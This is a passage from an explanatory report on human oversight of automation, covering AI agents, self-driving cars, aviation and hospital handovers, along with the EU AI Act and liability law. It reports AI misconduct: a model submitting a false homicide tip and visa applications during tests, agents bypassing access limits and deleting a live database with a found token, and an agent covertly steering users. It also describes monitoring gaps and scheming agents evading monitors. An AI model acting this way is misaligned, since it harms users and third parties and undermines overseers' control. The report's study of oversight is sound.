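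Even with better information about each step, a supervisor can miss a problem that appears only across many steps. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that manages a professor's correspondence and declines meetings on her behalf. Each refusal is reasonable, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor, but over a week most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The professor cares about supervising her students and would object to this pattern, but she could approve every refusal without seeing it. Checking everything would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and if she looked only at weekly totals, she would discover the problem after the students had missed their meetings.

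Baum and colleagues therefore argue that people should do more of their supervising before the agent starts. Under their proposal, the professor writes down what the agent is for, what it may not do, which commitments matter most and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards she reads the records and revises her instructions. As in Kiener's account of the roadworks crash, she must answer for any harm within the scope of her role, even if she was not at fault.

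This gives her time to think and a view of the whole pattern, which an approval request does not. But she may skim the records as carelessly as she would have clicked "approve". Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the process could produce well-kept documents but no real control. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave it to future experiments to test how well people write such instructions and how many records they can inspect before their attention fades. They also conclude that if nobody can oversee a high-risk agent effectively, companies should wait before deploying it.

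### Measuring a person's share of the outcome

Logs can also help to show whether a supervisor makes any difference. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a measure based on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A yes-or-no outcome has an entropy of one bit if both answers are equally likely, and zero if the answer is certain. They define a person's share of causal responsibility as:

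Resp(Z) = H(Z / Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally carried out. Y₁ to Yₘ are the information the automation collects, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the slash inside the brackets means "given". The bottom of the fraction is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and the top is the uncertainty that remains once everything the automation did is known. The result is 0 if the automation fully determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of it. If a person receives a recommendation Y and makes the final decision, the formula reduces to H(Z/Y) / H(Z).

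Suppose a system recommends "yes" and "no" equally often, and a reviewer follows both kinds of recommendation at the same rate, p. The final answers are then also split evenly, so H(Z) is one bit, and:

H(Z/Y) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If she follows 98% of the recommendations, the two terms are about 0.03 and 0.11, which leaves 0.14 bits of the outcome unexplained by the recommendation, so her share is 14%. If she follows 80%, the terms are about 0.26 and 0.46, which leaves 0.72 bits, so her share is 72%. A reviewer who accepts four out of five recommendations might not expect to be credited with nearly three-quarters of the outcome.

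Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified model of an autonomous weapon whose operator can always overrule it. They found that people's share of responsibility is often low even when they have major functions, and concluded that broad policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading. The operator's share was no larger when she had to authorise each attack than when she could only abort it, because she had the final say in both cases. This may overstate the share of an operator who can only abort, since the attack goes ahead if she is distracted and does nothing.

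The measure's main weakness is that it counts random disagreement as a contribution. Douer and Meyer assume that the combined system has no internal noise, so they credit the person with all the remaining uncertainty. A reviewer who ignored the recommendation and flipped a coin would score 1, the highest possible share. One who reversed every recommendation would score 0, because the recommendation would still predict the outcome perfectly. A reviewer who overturned 2% of cases at random would score 0.14, the same as an expert who checked every case and corrected the 2% that were wrong.

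A low score is therefore a reason to investigate whether the supervisor adds anything, but a high score is not evidence of good supervision. An auditor would also need to know how often her disagreements were correct and how much harm they prevented. The model doesn't include timing, so the score doesn't reflect whether she had ten seconds or ten hours to review a decision. The score is also an average over many decisions, not a measure of responsibility for a single crash. Finally, the model describes how an ideal decision-maker would behave. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) examines whether it predicts what real people do.

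### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many used in hiring. Under Article 14, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
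- stay aware that they may be inclined to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 26(2) also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

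Many AI agents that do office work are not high-risk, so Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not cover them. It also doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which the Act leaves mainly to EU safety laws for those sectors. For high-risk agents, Baum and colleagues argue that instructions set in advance can form part of effective oversight, but they think each agent's compliance has to be judged case by case.

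The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, was to apply Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Whether the 2024 dates still apply depends on what became of that proposal, which companies can check in the current consolidated text of the Act.

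Judged by the six questions, the Act is fairly demanding about information, competence, authority and the ability to intervene. It is weaker on attention, where it mainly calls for awareness of over-reliance, and it sets no minimum time for a decision. A recruitment firm could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and then expect each of them to check 400 applications a day. A regulator might well decide that this was not effective oversight, but would have to argue it from the general wording of Article 14. Gaube and colleagues warn that such requirements are difficult to turn into tests.

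## How do handovers work and fail when AI agents do the task?

An AI agent can usually stop and wait for an answer, which a car on a motorway can't do. That removes the deadline behind many failed handovers on the road, but it helps only if the agent stops before it does any damage. In two of the best-documented failures, the agent acted without making a takeover request, and people found out afterwards.

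### One task from start to finish

Suppose an online shop has charged some customers twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the fault, refund the customers and email them an apology. Control can pass between her and the agent at seven points, and her instruction is the first and largest. The agent has to settle whatever she leaves out, which here includes whether it may change the live payment records and what to do about a customer who really did order the same thing twice.

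After a few minutes, the agent asks her to clarify whether it should return the money or give store credit. This gives her one decision, and the agent keeps the rest of the task. The agent then asks for her approval to run a command that will alter 212 payment records. She finds this harder to answer because knowing the shop's refund policy isn't enough. She has to work out what the command will do to records she hasn't looked at.

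She then notices that the agent is rewriting the checkout page, which already works, so she interrupts it. No alert prompted her, so this safeguard depends on monitoring, and stopping the agent halfway may leave some files changed and others not. When the agent reaches the bank's login page, she takes over the browser, much as a driver takes the wheel, enters her password and a security code, and hands control back.

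Some of the payments were in euros, and she isn't sure how the refunds affect the shop's tax return. She escalates the question to an accountant, who knows only what the developer passes on. Finally she reviews 900 changed lines of code, a list of refunds and 212 draft emails. She can reverse the code changes after approving them, but she can't unsend the emails.

If a customer gets the wrong refund, the logs will show that the developer approved the command and the finished work. But the mistake may have come from her instruction, and no log records what she left out of it. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, discuss a "proxy gap", which arises when software acts for someone who neither fully understands how it gets its results nor fully controls them. They recommend looking for such gaps during design by comparing what the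 system does with each person's role. Experts rated the documents this method produced higher than those from a standard method on six of seven measures. However, most of the study's participants were students, and nobody has yet validated the method on a real industrial project.

### What happens to the deadline

The developer can think about the payment command over lunch, but the shop is still charging people twice while the agent waits.

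Employers also have a reason to shorten the time agents wait for people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a figure from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that its staff's Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A manager who sees this may well conclude that the approval requests should be removed. Unlike on the road, where physics limits the time available for a handover, somebody in an office chooses that limit, usually while thinking about costs.

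One person may also supervise several agents. According to Pistillo and colleagues, as of November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If an agent's workday is eight hours and a researcher spends half of her day reviewing, she has about five minutes to review each hour of agent work.

The reviewer has one advantage over a driver who looks up from a book and can't replay the last ten minutes of traffic, because an agent can leave a record of every step it took. But reading hours of records is slow, and if she asks the agent for a summary instead, she is relying on the system she is supposed to check. Some of the airline pilots returning from a rest had similar trouble finding out what their colleague had already done.

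### How people supervise agents in practice

The largest published measurements come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. It draws on sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public programming interface. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message.

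Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, it asked a question, or the user interrupted. The longest one in a thousand stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch this off. People who had used it fewer than 50 times switched approval off in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work) compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

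That is plausible, but the interruption figures are weak evidence of careful monitoring. People who approve every step have little left to interrupt, so the interruption rate would probably rise as approvals fell, however closely people were watching. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching mistakes. The table lists the most common reasons, which Claude itself identified from 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

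| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
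| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

If these proportions also hold for experienced users, they stepped in to correct the agent or add missing context in only about 3% of turns.

The clarifying questions are more encouraging. Claude Code asked them more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not have been stopping at the right moments. Usage data can't show whether it was, so a researcher would need to set tasks in which she knew where the agent lacked something it needed, then see whether it asked.

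People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of all tool calls appeared to be irreversible, but at that rate an agent that made 500 calls during a long task would take about four irreversible actions. Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

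When Claude Code asks for permission, people nearly always give it. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, puts the approval rate at 93%. Some people surely approve without reading, but the approval rate doesn't prove it. If 93 out of 100 requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 93. Judging how well people review requires knowing how many of the harmful requests they reject.

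A company could find out by planting requests that a reviewer should refuse. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays and measures how often they notice. Apollo Research has run similar tests on the automatic monitors that watch agents at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues report that no company has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

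The closest evidence cited is a 2026 trial, published by Anthropic, in which an AI agent was secretly assigned to favour one option. The people it was helping chose that option 86% of the time. This suggests that a person can make the final decision without having much influence on it, though how worrying the result is depends on how many people would have chosen the same option anyway.

Some companies have responded to the large number of approval requests by adding another AI system to answer them. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, has an automatic reviewer that blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. It sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can then try something narrower or choose a different tool. Only about 7% of chats that use the reviewer interrupt the user. Having fewer pointless prompts may help people take the remaining ones seriously, but they may never hear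 about an action that the reviewer blocked.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing the model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. The model filled in the form as though it were a witness, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the website gave no description of the killer.

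The handover failed because the instructions were incomplete. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the testers had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive but, in Anthropic's words, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions." A list of forbidden actions doesn't cover harmful actions that its writer failed to anticipate.

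The testers could have prevented the tip by requiring approval before the model submitted anything, or by keeping it off live websites. Once the test was running, nobody had a chance to intervene. The police didn't know about the tip either. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) says Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police then found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

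Anthropic did answer for the incident in several ways. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes this and other cases, including some in which models worked around access restrictions. The company notified the government agencies concerned and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company was also changing its training.

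Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases it had found as minimal. That seems right, but the harm stayed small partly because nobody outside the company had acted on the visa applications its models filed in other tests. The models submitted 20 applications on a US government website, one in May and 19 in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) says that none had been processed when they were discovered.

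It is less clear whose job it was to notice. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office about earlier incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, members of Congress had already asked whether anyone collected the network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". If nobody was, that is a gap in active responsibility that existed before any model did anything wrong.

### Nine seconds

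In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, gives a detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the company's real data, and the agent deleted it in nine seconds without asking anyone.

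The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories and emails.

Nobody could have stopped the deletion once it began, so the question is who could have prevented it. Crane blames Cursor, whose safety rules barred the agent from taking destructive actions unless the user requested them. He blames the hosting company, Railway, even more, because its system accepted the deletion without requiring confirmation and stored the volume's backups in the same place as the data. He says he created the token for a minor task and did not know it could delete anything.

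Railway's account differs in part. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens were available, but admits that the setup process made it easy to create one with too much access. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the deletion was delayed for 48 hours and could be cancelled, but the same command sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to programs. It also kept separate backups for disasters and eventually recovered the data.

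Each company could therefore have added a safeguard against the deletion. Crane's company could also have checked what the token allowed and kept a separate recent backup, although he had some excuse for not knowing about either problem. His post is unusual among accounts of failed automation because the operator wrote the first version, and it blames the suppliers.

Crane also asked the agent to explain its actions, and it listed the rules it had broken. He treats this list as a confession, but it is better evidence that the rules were in place than of why the agent ignored them, because a language model can write a convincing explanation of an action without identifying its actual cause.

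### "User error" at Amazon

In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services tool that customers use to track their spending stopped working in one region. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, to make some changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon rejected this version and attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same thing. It received no customer inquiries about the interruption and denied the newspaper's claim of a second one. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users decide what it may do.

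The two explanations are compatible. Someone gave the agent too much access, and the agent used it to do something drastic. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment. But an engineer who wanted to make a small change might have hesitated before deleting everything. The reason to restrict an agent's access is that the agent might not hesitate.

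The engineers could have stopped the change by leaving the approval requests on, and Amazon could have stopped it by requiring a second person to agree. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. That is a sensible response to an organisational weakness, but it is hard to reconcile with the phrase "user error", which makes the engineer sound like the cause. Amazon did not name anyone, so this is at most a mild case of a moral crumple zone. Amazon both employed the user and developed the tool, so "user error" protected the reputation of a product it sells.

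### When AI reviews the work of AI

Closer human review might have helped in all three incidents. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the companies building the most capable AI are moving towards less human review. They use "Handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research to agents until no person directs, reviews or authorises it, which is more lasting than a handover. They divide this delegation into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions.

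By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. People at Anthropic and OpenAI review only a small fraction of what agents do. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, which is one or two in every thousand, so they must process between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week. People read about 50 of those, or at most one in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding sessions went to a person.

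Even when a monitor works, people can be slow to act. OpenAI described one incident in which its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company did not shut the agent down for another two and a half hours. As with drivers, a quick first response did not mean that effective action soon followed. Delays could be much longer in a crisis. If a single incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers reading 50 a week would need nearly two years to get through them, though Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up in an emergency.

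The central worry is that the agents may have goals their developers did not intend. Such an agent could influence how the company trains and tests the next model, and the monitors might miss this because they share the agent's blind spots. With so few people checking, the problem could pass from one generation of models to the next.

The best reply is that a tiny percentage doesn't necessarily mean weak oversight. Nobody could read 50 million transcripts a week, so without automatic monitoring most would go unread. Banks likewise use software to pick out suspicious card payments instead of having staff inspect every one. The figures also count only dedicated safety reviews, and leave out the engineers who check an agent's code as part of their ordinary work. Pistillo and colleagues themselves report that people still set the broad direction of research and make the major decisions, such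 as whether to release a model. Anthropic has said that Claude was not working fully autonomously in any part of AI research that it measured. It also says that good oversight by ordinary users means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and doesn't require approving every action.

This reply addresses the percentage but not the worry about quality. A bank learns about the fraud it missed when customers complain, but a company might never learn that an agent had spoiled a safety test. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the human part of its review process. It has also reported that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, so engineers' ordinary checks may be weaker than they sound.

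Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to tell governments how many planted flaws get past both the monitors and the people, and how long people take to deal with a problem after a monitor flags it. They also want companies to list the decisions they will never delegate. The figures on missed flaws and response times would do more to settle the argument than the share of transcripts that people read. A company whose reviewers caught nearly every planted flaw could fairly say that 50 transcripts a week was enough.

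### Who is liable for what an agent does

An AI agent can't be sued, because it is not a legal person. Courts mostly have to apply the ordinary rules of contract, negligence and product liability to the people and companies involved, and those rules tend to place the loss on the organisation that deployed the agent.

In an early case from 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Under a similar California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care, so the law doesn't make them automatically liable.

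The employee who gave the instruction or clicked "approve" is less exposed to legal liability, though she might still lose her job. Employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so an injured customer would usually sue the shop and not its developer.

Companies that make agents protect themselves through their standard contract terms. These typically make the customer responsible for how it uses the agent, promise little about the results and cap what the developer has to pay, often at the previous year's fees. The law can limit such terms. In English law, for example, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other exclusions in standard terms have to be reasonable. But the harm an agent does in an office is mostly financial, and exclusions are most likely to hold for financial harm.

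People outside the contract may find it even harder to recover financial losses, because English and American courts are generally reluctant to award damages for such losses based on negligence alone. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will help some victims because it treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. However, only individuals can claim under it, and it does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes.

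The rental businesses in the PocketOS case would gain nothing from a rule like that. Their contracts were with PocketOS, so they would have to claim against a small company that was itself a victim. PocketOS could try to recover the money from Railway or Cursor, within any limits it had accepted when it signed up. Anthropic, which supplied the model, is further removed from the rental businesses. Crane wrote that his company had contacted lawyers.

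A person who sent police the same false tip as the model could have faced prosecution. But making a false report is usually a crime only if the person making it knows it is false, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it.

The UK rules for self-driving cars leave a similar gap in criminal law, but they partly fill it with a regulator and compulsory insurance. Businesses that use AI agents have no general duty to buy equivalent insurance, so a car rental firm that loses three months of bookings has to bear the cost itself while its suppliers argue about who was at fault.

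## How should a system manage a handover?

It is usually best to avoid urgent handovers by building a machine that can reach a safe state by itself. If a person must take over, the system should warn her early, tell her what is happening, check that she has taken control and be ready in case she doesn't respond. The evidence for these steps is uneven, and some of the best comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients at the end of a shift.

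### Before the alert

A driver reading a book would have more than ten seconds to take over if her car received notice of roadworks before its sensors detected the cones. At 70 miles an hour, each extra kilometre of warning gives her another 32 seconds, and a map update or a report from a car ahead could provide several kilometres. But predictions are sometimes wrong, and a driver who has put her book down twice for nothing may ignore the third warning. The car could reduce this problem by giving a quiet notice when a handover is likely and a transition demand only when it is certain. The evidence on how drivers respond to two-stage warnings is less firm than the arithmetic.

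The car also needs to detect whether the driver can respond. If a camera picks up signs that she has fallen asleep ten miles before the motorway exit, the car can wake her with minutes to spare or plan to stop at a service area. Detecting this nine seconds into the handover would be much less useful. The experiments on napping drivers show why the check matters, but they don't show that a car can do it reliably. Open eyes are weak evidence that someone is ready to drive, since people who have just woken from deep sleep can respond promptly and then drive badly.

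### The alert and the time allowed

An alert should combine sound, light and vibration. People responded more slowly to a purely visual request in the few experiments that tested one, and a combination reaches more people with disabilities. The Department for Transport has asked whether all makes of car should use the same kind of transition demand. Someone who has just hired a car shouldn't have to learn what its chime means with only seconds to respond, but a standard adopted too early could lock in a poor design.

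The alert should also give the reason for the handover. "Lane closed ahead, lorry on your right" would give the driver two facts that would otherwise take her seconds to find. The evidence comes mainly from accidents such as Air France 447, where the crew received no message that their airspeed readings were unreliable. These accidents show the harm of leaving people uninformed, but not how much a driver can absorb in ten seconds.

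The time a user has to take over should depend partly on what they were doing. People take longer when they are holding something, and much longer after sleep. A car can often detect that a film is playing or that the seat is tilted back, so it could issue the demand to take over earlier. The law could still set a fixed minimum time, so that users would have one number to remember.

### Confirming the transfer

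Pilots have a simple way to settle who is flying. According to the aviation magazine Flying, the FAA has found that misunderstandings about who had control have caused accidents. Such a misunderstanding can leave both pilots trying to fly, or neither.

*Positive transfer of controls* (2008) describes the recommended exchange between an instructor and a student. The instructor says, "You have the flight controls," the student answers, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats the first sentence. They also check visually that the right person has hold of the controls. The exchange takes a few seconds and leaves little doubt about who is flying. But a pilot who announces that he has the controls, as the copilot on Air France 447 did almost at once, may not understand the situation.

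Doctors going off shift have to pass on knowledge as well as responsibility, so some hospitals use a procedure called I-PASS. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the important points so the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

The main trial of this approach, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), compared results from 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced the procedure for junior doctors.

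| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other improvements over the same period might explain some of the drop. If the hospitals had simply been treating healthier patients, unpreventable harm should have fallen too, but it barely changed, as the last row of the table shows. However, errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation and a publicity campaign, so the trial can't show how much the five-part procedure achieved by itself.

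Later research on I-PASS is mostly favourable. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review by the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, concludes with moderate certainty that I-PASS probably improves results for patients, based on ten studies, mostly in teaching hospitals. AONL's *Hand-off tool reduces adverse events, study finds* (2022) describes a study at 32 hospitals in which reported harm related to handovers fell by 47%. However, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that written handovers were still better after 18 months but that readmissions had not changed significantly.

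There is no time for a two-minute conversation when a car hands over control, but the car can confirm the transfer in a simpler way. It could keep steering until the driver has looked at the road and gripped the wheel, then announce that she has control and release it. This would guard against accidental and hasty takeovers. The confirmation must never delay an emergency response, though. If the driver sees a child in the road and stamps on the brake, the car should brake at once and afterwards settle who is driving.

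Confirmation would not protect a British user who never responds, because she becomes liable at the deadline anyway.

### After the takeover, or without one

The car should keep helping for a few seconds after the driver takes control, for example by leaving emergency braking on and warning her about vehicles beside her. In the large study of Level 2 driving, the danger often peaked just after the system had switched off, so help would be most useful when many systems stop giving it. The study did not test whether such help prevents crashes.

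If nobody takes over, how well the car stops depends on how early it prepares. A car in the middle lane could start moving towards the side of the road as soon as it asks the driver to take over, instead of waiting ten seconds and then stopping where it is. It would sometimes change lanes unnecessarily, because most people do respond, but that seems a minor drawback if the lane change is safe.

### What a recorder can prove

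The Department for Transport describes three kinds of record that could help reconstruct a handover. Draft UN guidelines cover the first two, and many ordinary cars already have the third.

| Record | What it is likely to contain | What it can help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamps | When the car starts and stops driving itself, when a person brakes or steers meanwhile, when the car makes an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision | Who was in control at a given moment |
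| Detailed data from a serious event | Sensor data, the vehicle's motion, and the steering, braking and acceleration that the system requested | What the car detected and what it tried to do |
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking and airbag deployment just before, during and after a crash | How fast the car was going and whether it braked |

In the earlier case, the woman takes the wheel at second seven and hits another car at second eight. The time stamps would show that she was driving. The detailed data might show that the automated system had requested the steering that made the car drift at second six, which could give her a defence. But none of these records would show whether she had seen the other car before she turned the wheel. A camera facing her could provide some evidence by showing where she was looking, but it would reduce her privacy, and people can look at something without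 noticing it.

The car also keeps detailed data only if it registers a serious event. If a confused driver swerves and happens to miss everyone, the car may keep only time stamps, so the company could learn little from the near miss.

Access to the data also matters, because the company that holds it may have an interest in the outcome. The Law Commissions recommended a legal duty to disclose data to insurers that need it to decide claims fairly. The Department for Transport was still discussing with industry what companies should share, how quickly and in what format. A driver facing prosecution needs the same data, perhaps more urgently than her insurer does.

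### Improve the handover, share control or remove the emergency

These steps all improve handovers, but they keep the basic arrangement, in which a person can stop watching and must sometimes take over at short notice. The strongest argument for this arrangement is that it lets people read on the motorway in cars that can't yet manage every situation. In the small study on real roads, everyone switched off the automation within ten seconds. However, safety still depends partly on the slowest people, and an alert won't help a driver who has had a stroke.

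Designers could instead keep the person involved throughout by using shared control. One simple form blends the driver's steering with the software's:

Steering applied = a × driver's steering + (1 − a) × system's steering

Here *a* is the driver's share of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose *a* is 0.3, the system is holding the car straight, and the startled driver jerks the wheel by ten degrees. The car responds as if she had turned the wheel by three. The system can then raise her share to 1 over a few seconds as her steering settles. Other designs apply forces to the wheel so that she can feel the steering the software has planned.

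Shared control is attractive because the driver is already steering when she has to take over. Steering is also more engaging than watching, and it gives her some of the practice that Bainbridge feared operators would lose. But blending her steering with the system's would weaken a correct swerve as much as a panicked one. She also can't read or do other things during the drive, which removes much of the reason for buying the car.

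Shared control would also be legally awkward. A user-in-charge is by definition not controlling the vehicle, so a British driver who shared the steering would probably be liable for a path that the software had partly chosen. A recorder would have to log both sets of inputs and the value of a to show what the driver and the software had each done. Shared control therefore looks more promising for a handover lasting a few seconds than for a three-hour drive.

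The third strategy is to remove urgent handovers. The vehicle handles its own emergencies, and people advise it remotely when it gets stuck.

### Vehicles with no user-in-charge

British law provides for "no-user-in-charge" features. While one is active, anyone in the vehicle is just a passenger, and the vehicle may be empty. A licensed operator must oversee the journey, which includes detecting and responding to problems. According to the Department for Transport, an operator can hire contractors for some of this work but keeps the legal responsibility.

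The Law Commissions distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. A remote assistant might look through the car's cameras, see that an object in the lane is an empty bag and tell the car it can proceed. The car still has to check whether the path is safe. A remote driver steers and brakes from a distance. The government is considering remote driving for limited purposes, such as moving a broken-down vehicle at low speed.

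Delay is one reason to keep remote driving slow. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about nine metres at 70 miles an hour but 1.3 metres at ten, the top speed Tesla said it allows its remote staff.

The Department for Transport says that remote assistance "should not be safety critical". That is a sensible aim, but an assistant's advice can still cause harm. The Law Commissions gave the example of an assistant who identifies an obstacle as a plastic bag when the bag contains concrete.

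### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

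The car responded correctly at first, but asking for help made things worse. In fairness to the agent, five other vehicles also passed the bus, including one that followed the robotaxi.

Every company had assured Senator Edward J. Markey's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. This car evidently didn't, at least when the advice was a plausible answer to its own question. The office asked whether a slow connection or an agent without a US driving licence might explain the mistake. Neither explanation looks especially likely, since the agent was in the United States and Waymo reports an average delay of 150 milliseconds for its domestic staff. But the investigation is continuing, and the preliminary account does not explain why the agent gave that answer.

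A better design would treat the agent's answer as one piece of evidence. If the car's own sensors had detected flashing lights, the system could have responded to a "No" by asking a second question or consulting a second agent, though the car might then have waited a little longer behind the bus. Under the British scheme, the authorised self-driving entity would probably be responsible for the car's decision to move, and the operator for the agent's training and workload.

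### When every car asks at once

Remote staff also have to cope with sudden surges in requests. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some responses.

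The city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters. Stopping a car may therefore endanger people elsewhere even when it keeps the passengers safe.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If 1,500 cars asked for help at the same time and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents with no other work would need almost 11 minutes to answer them all. By then, the first cars might need help again at another junction where the traffic lights are out.

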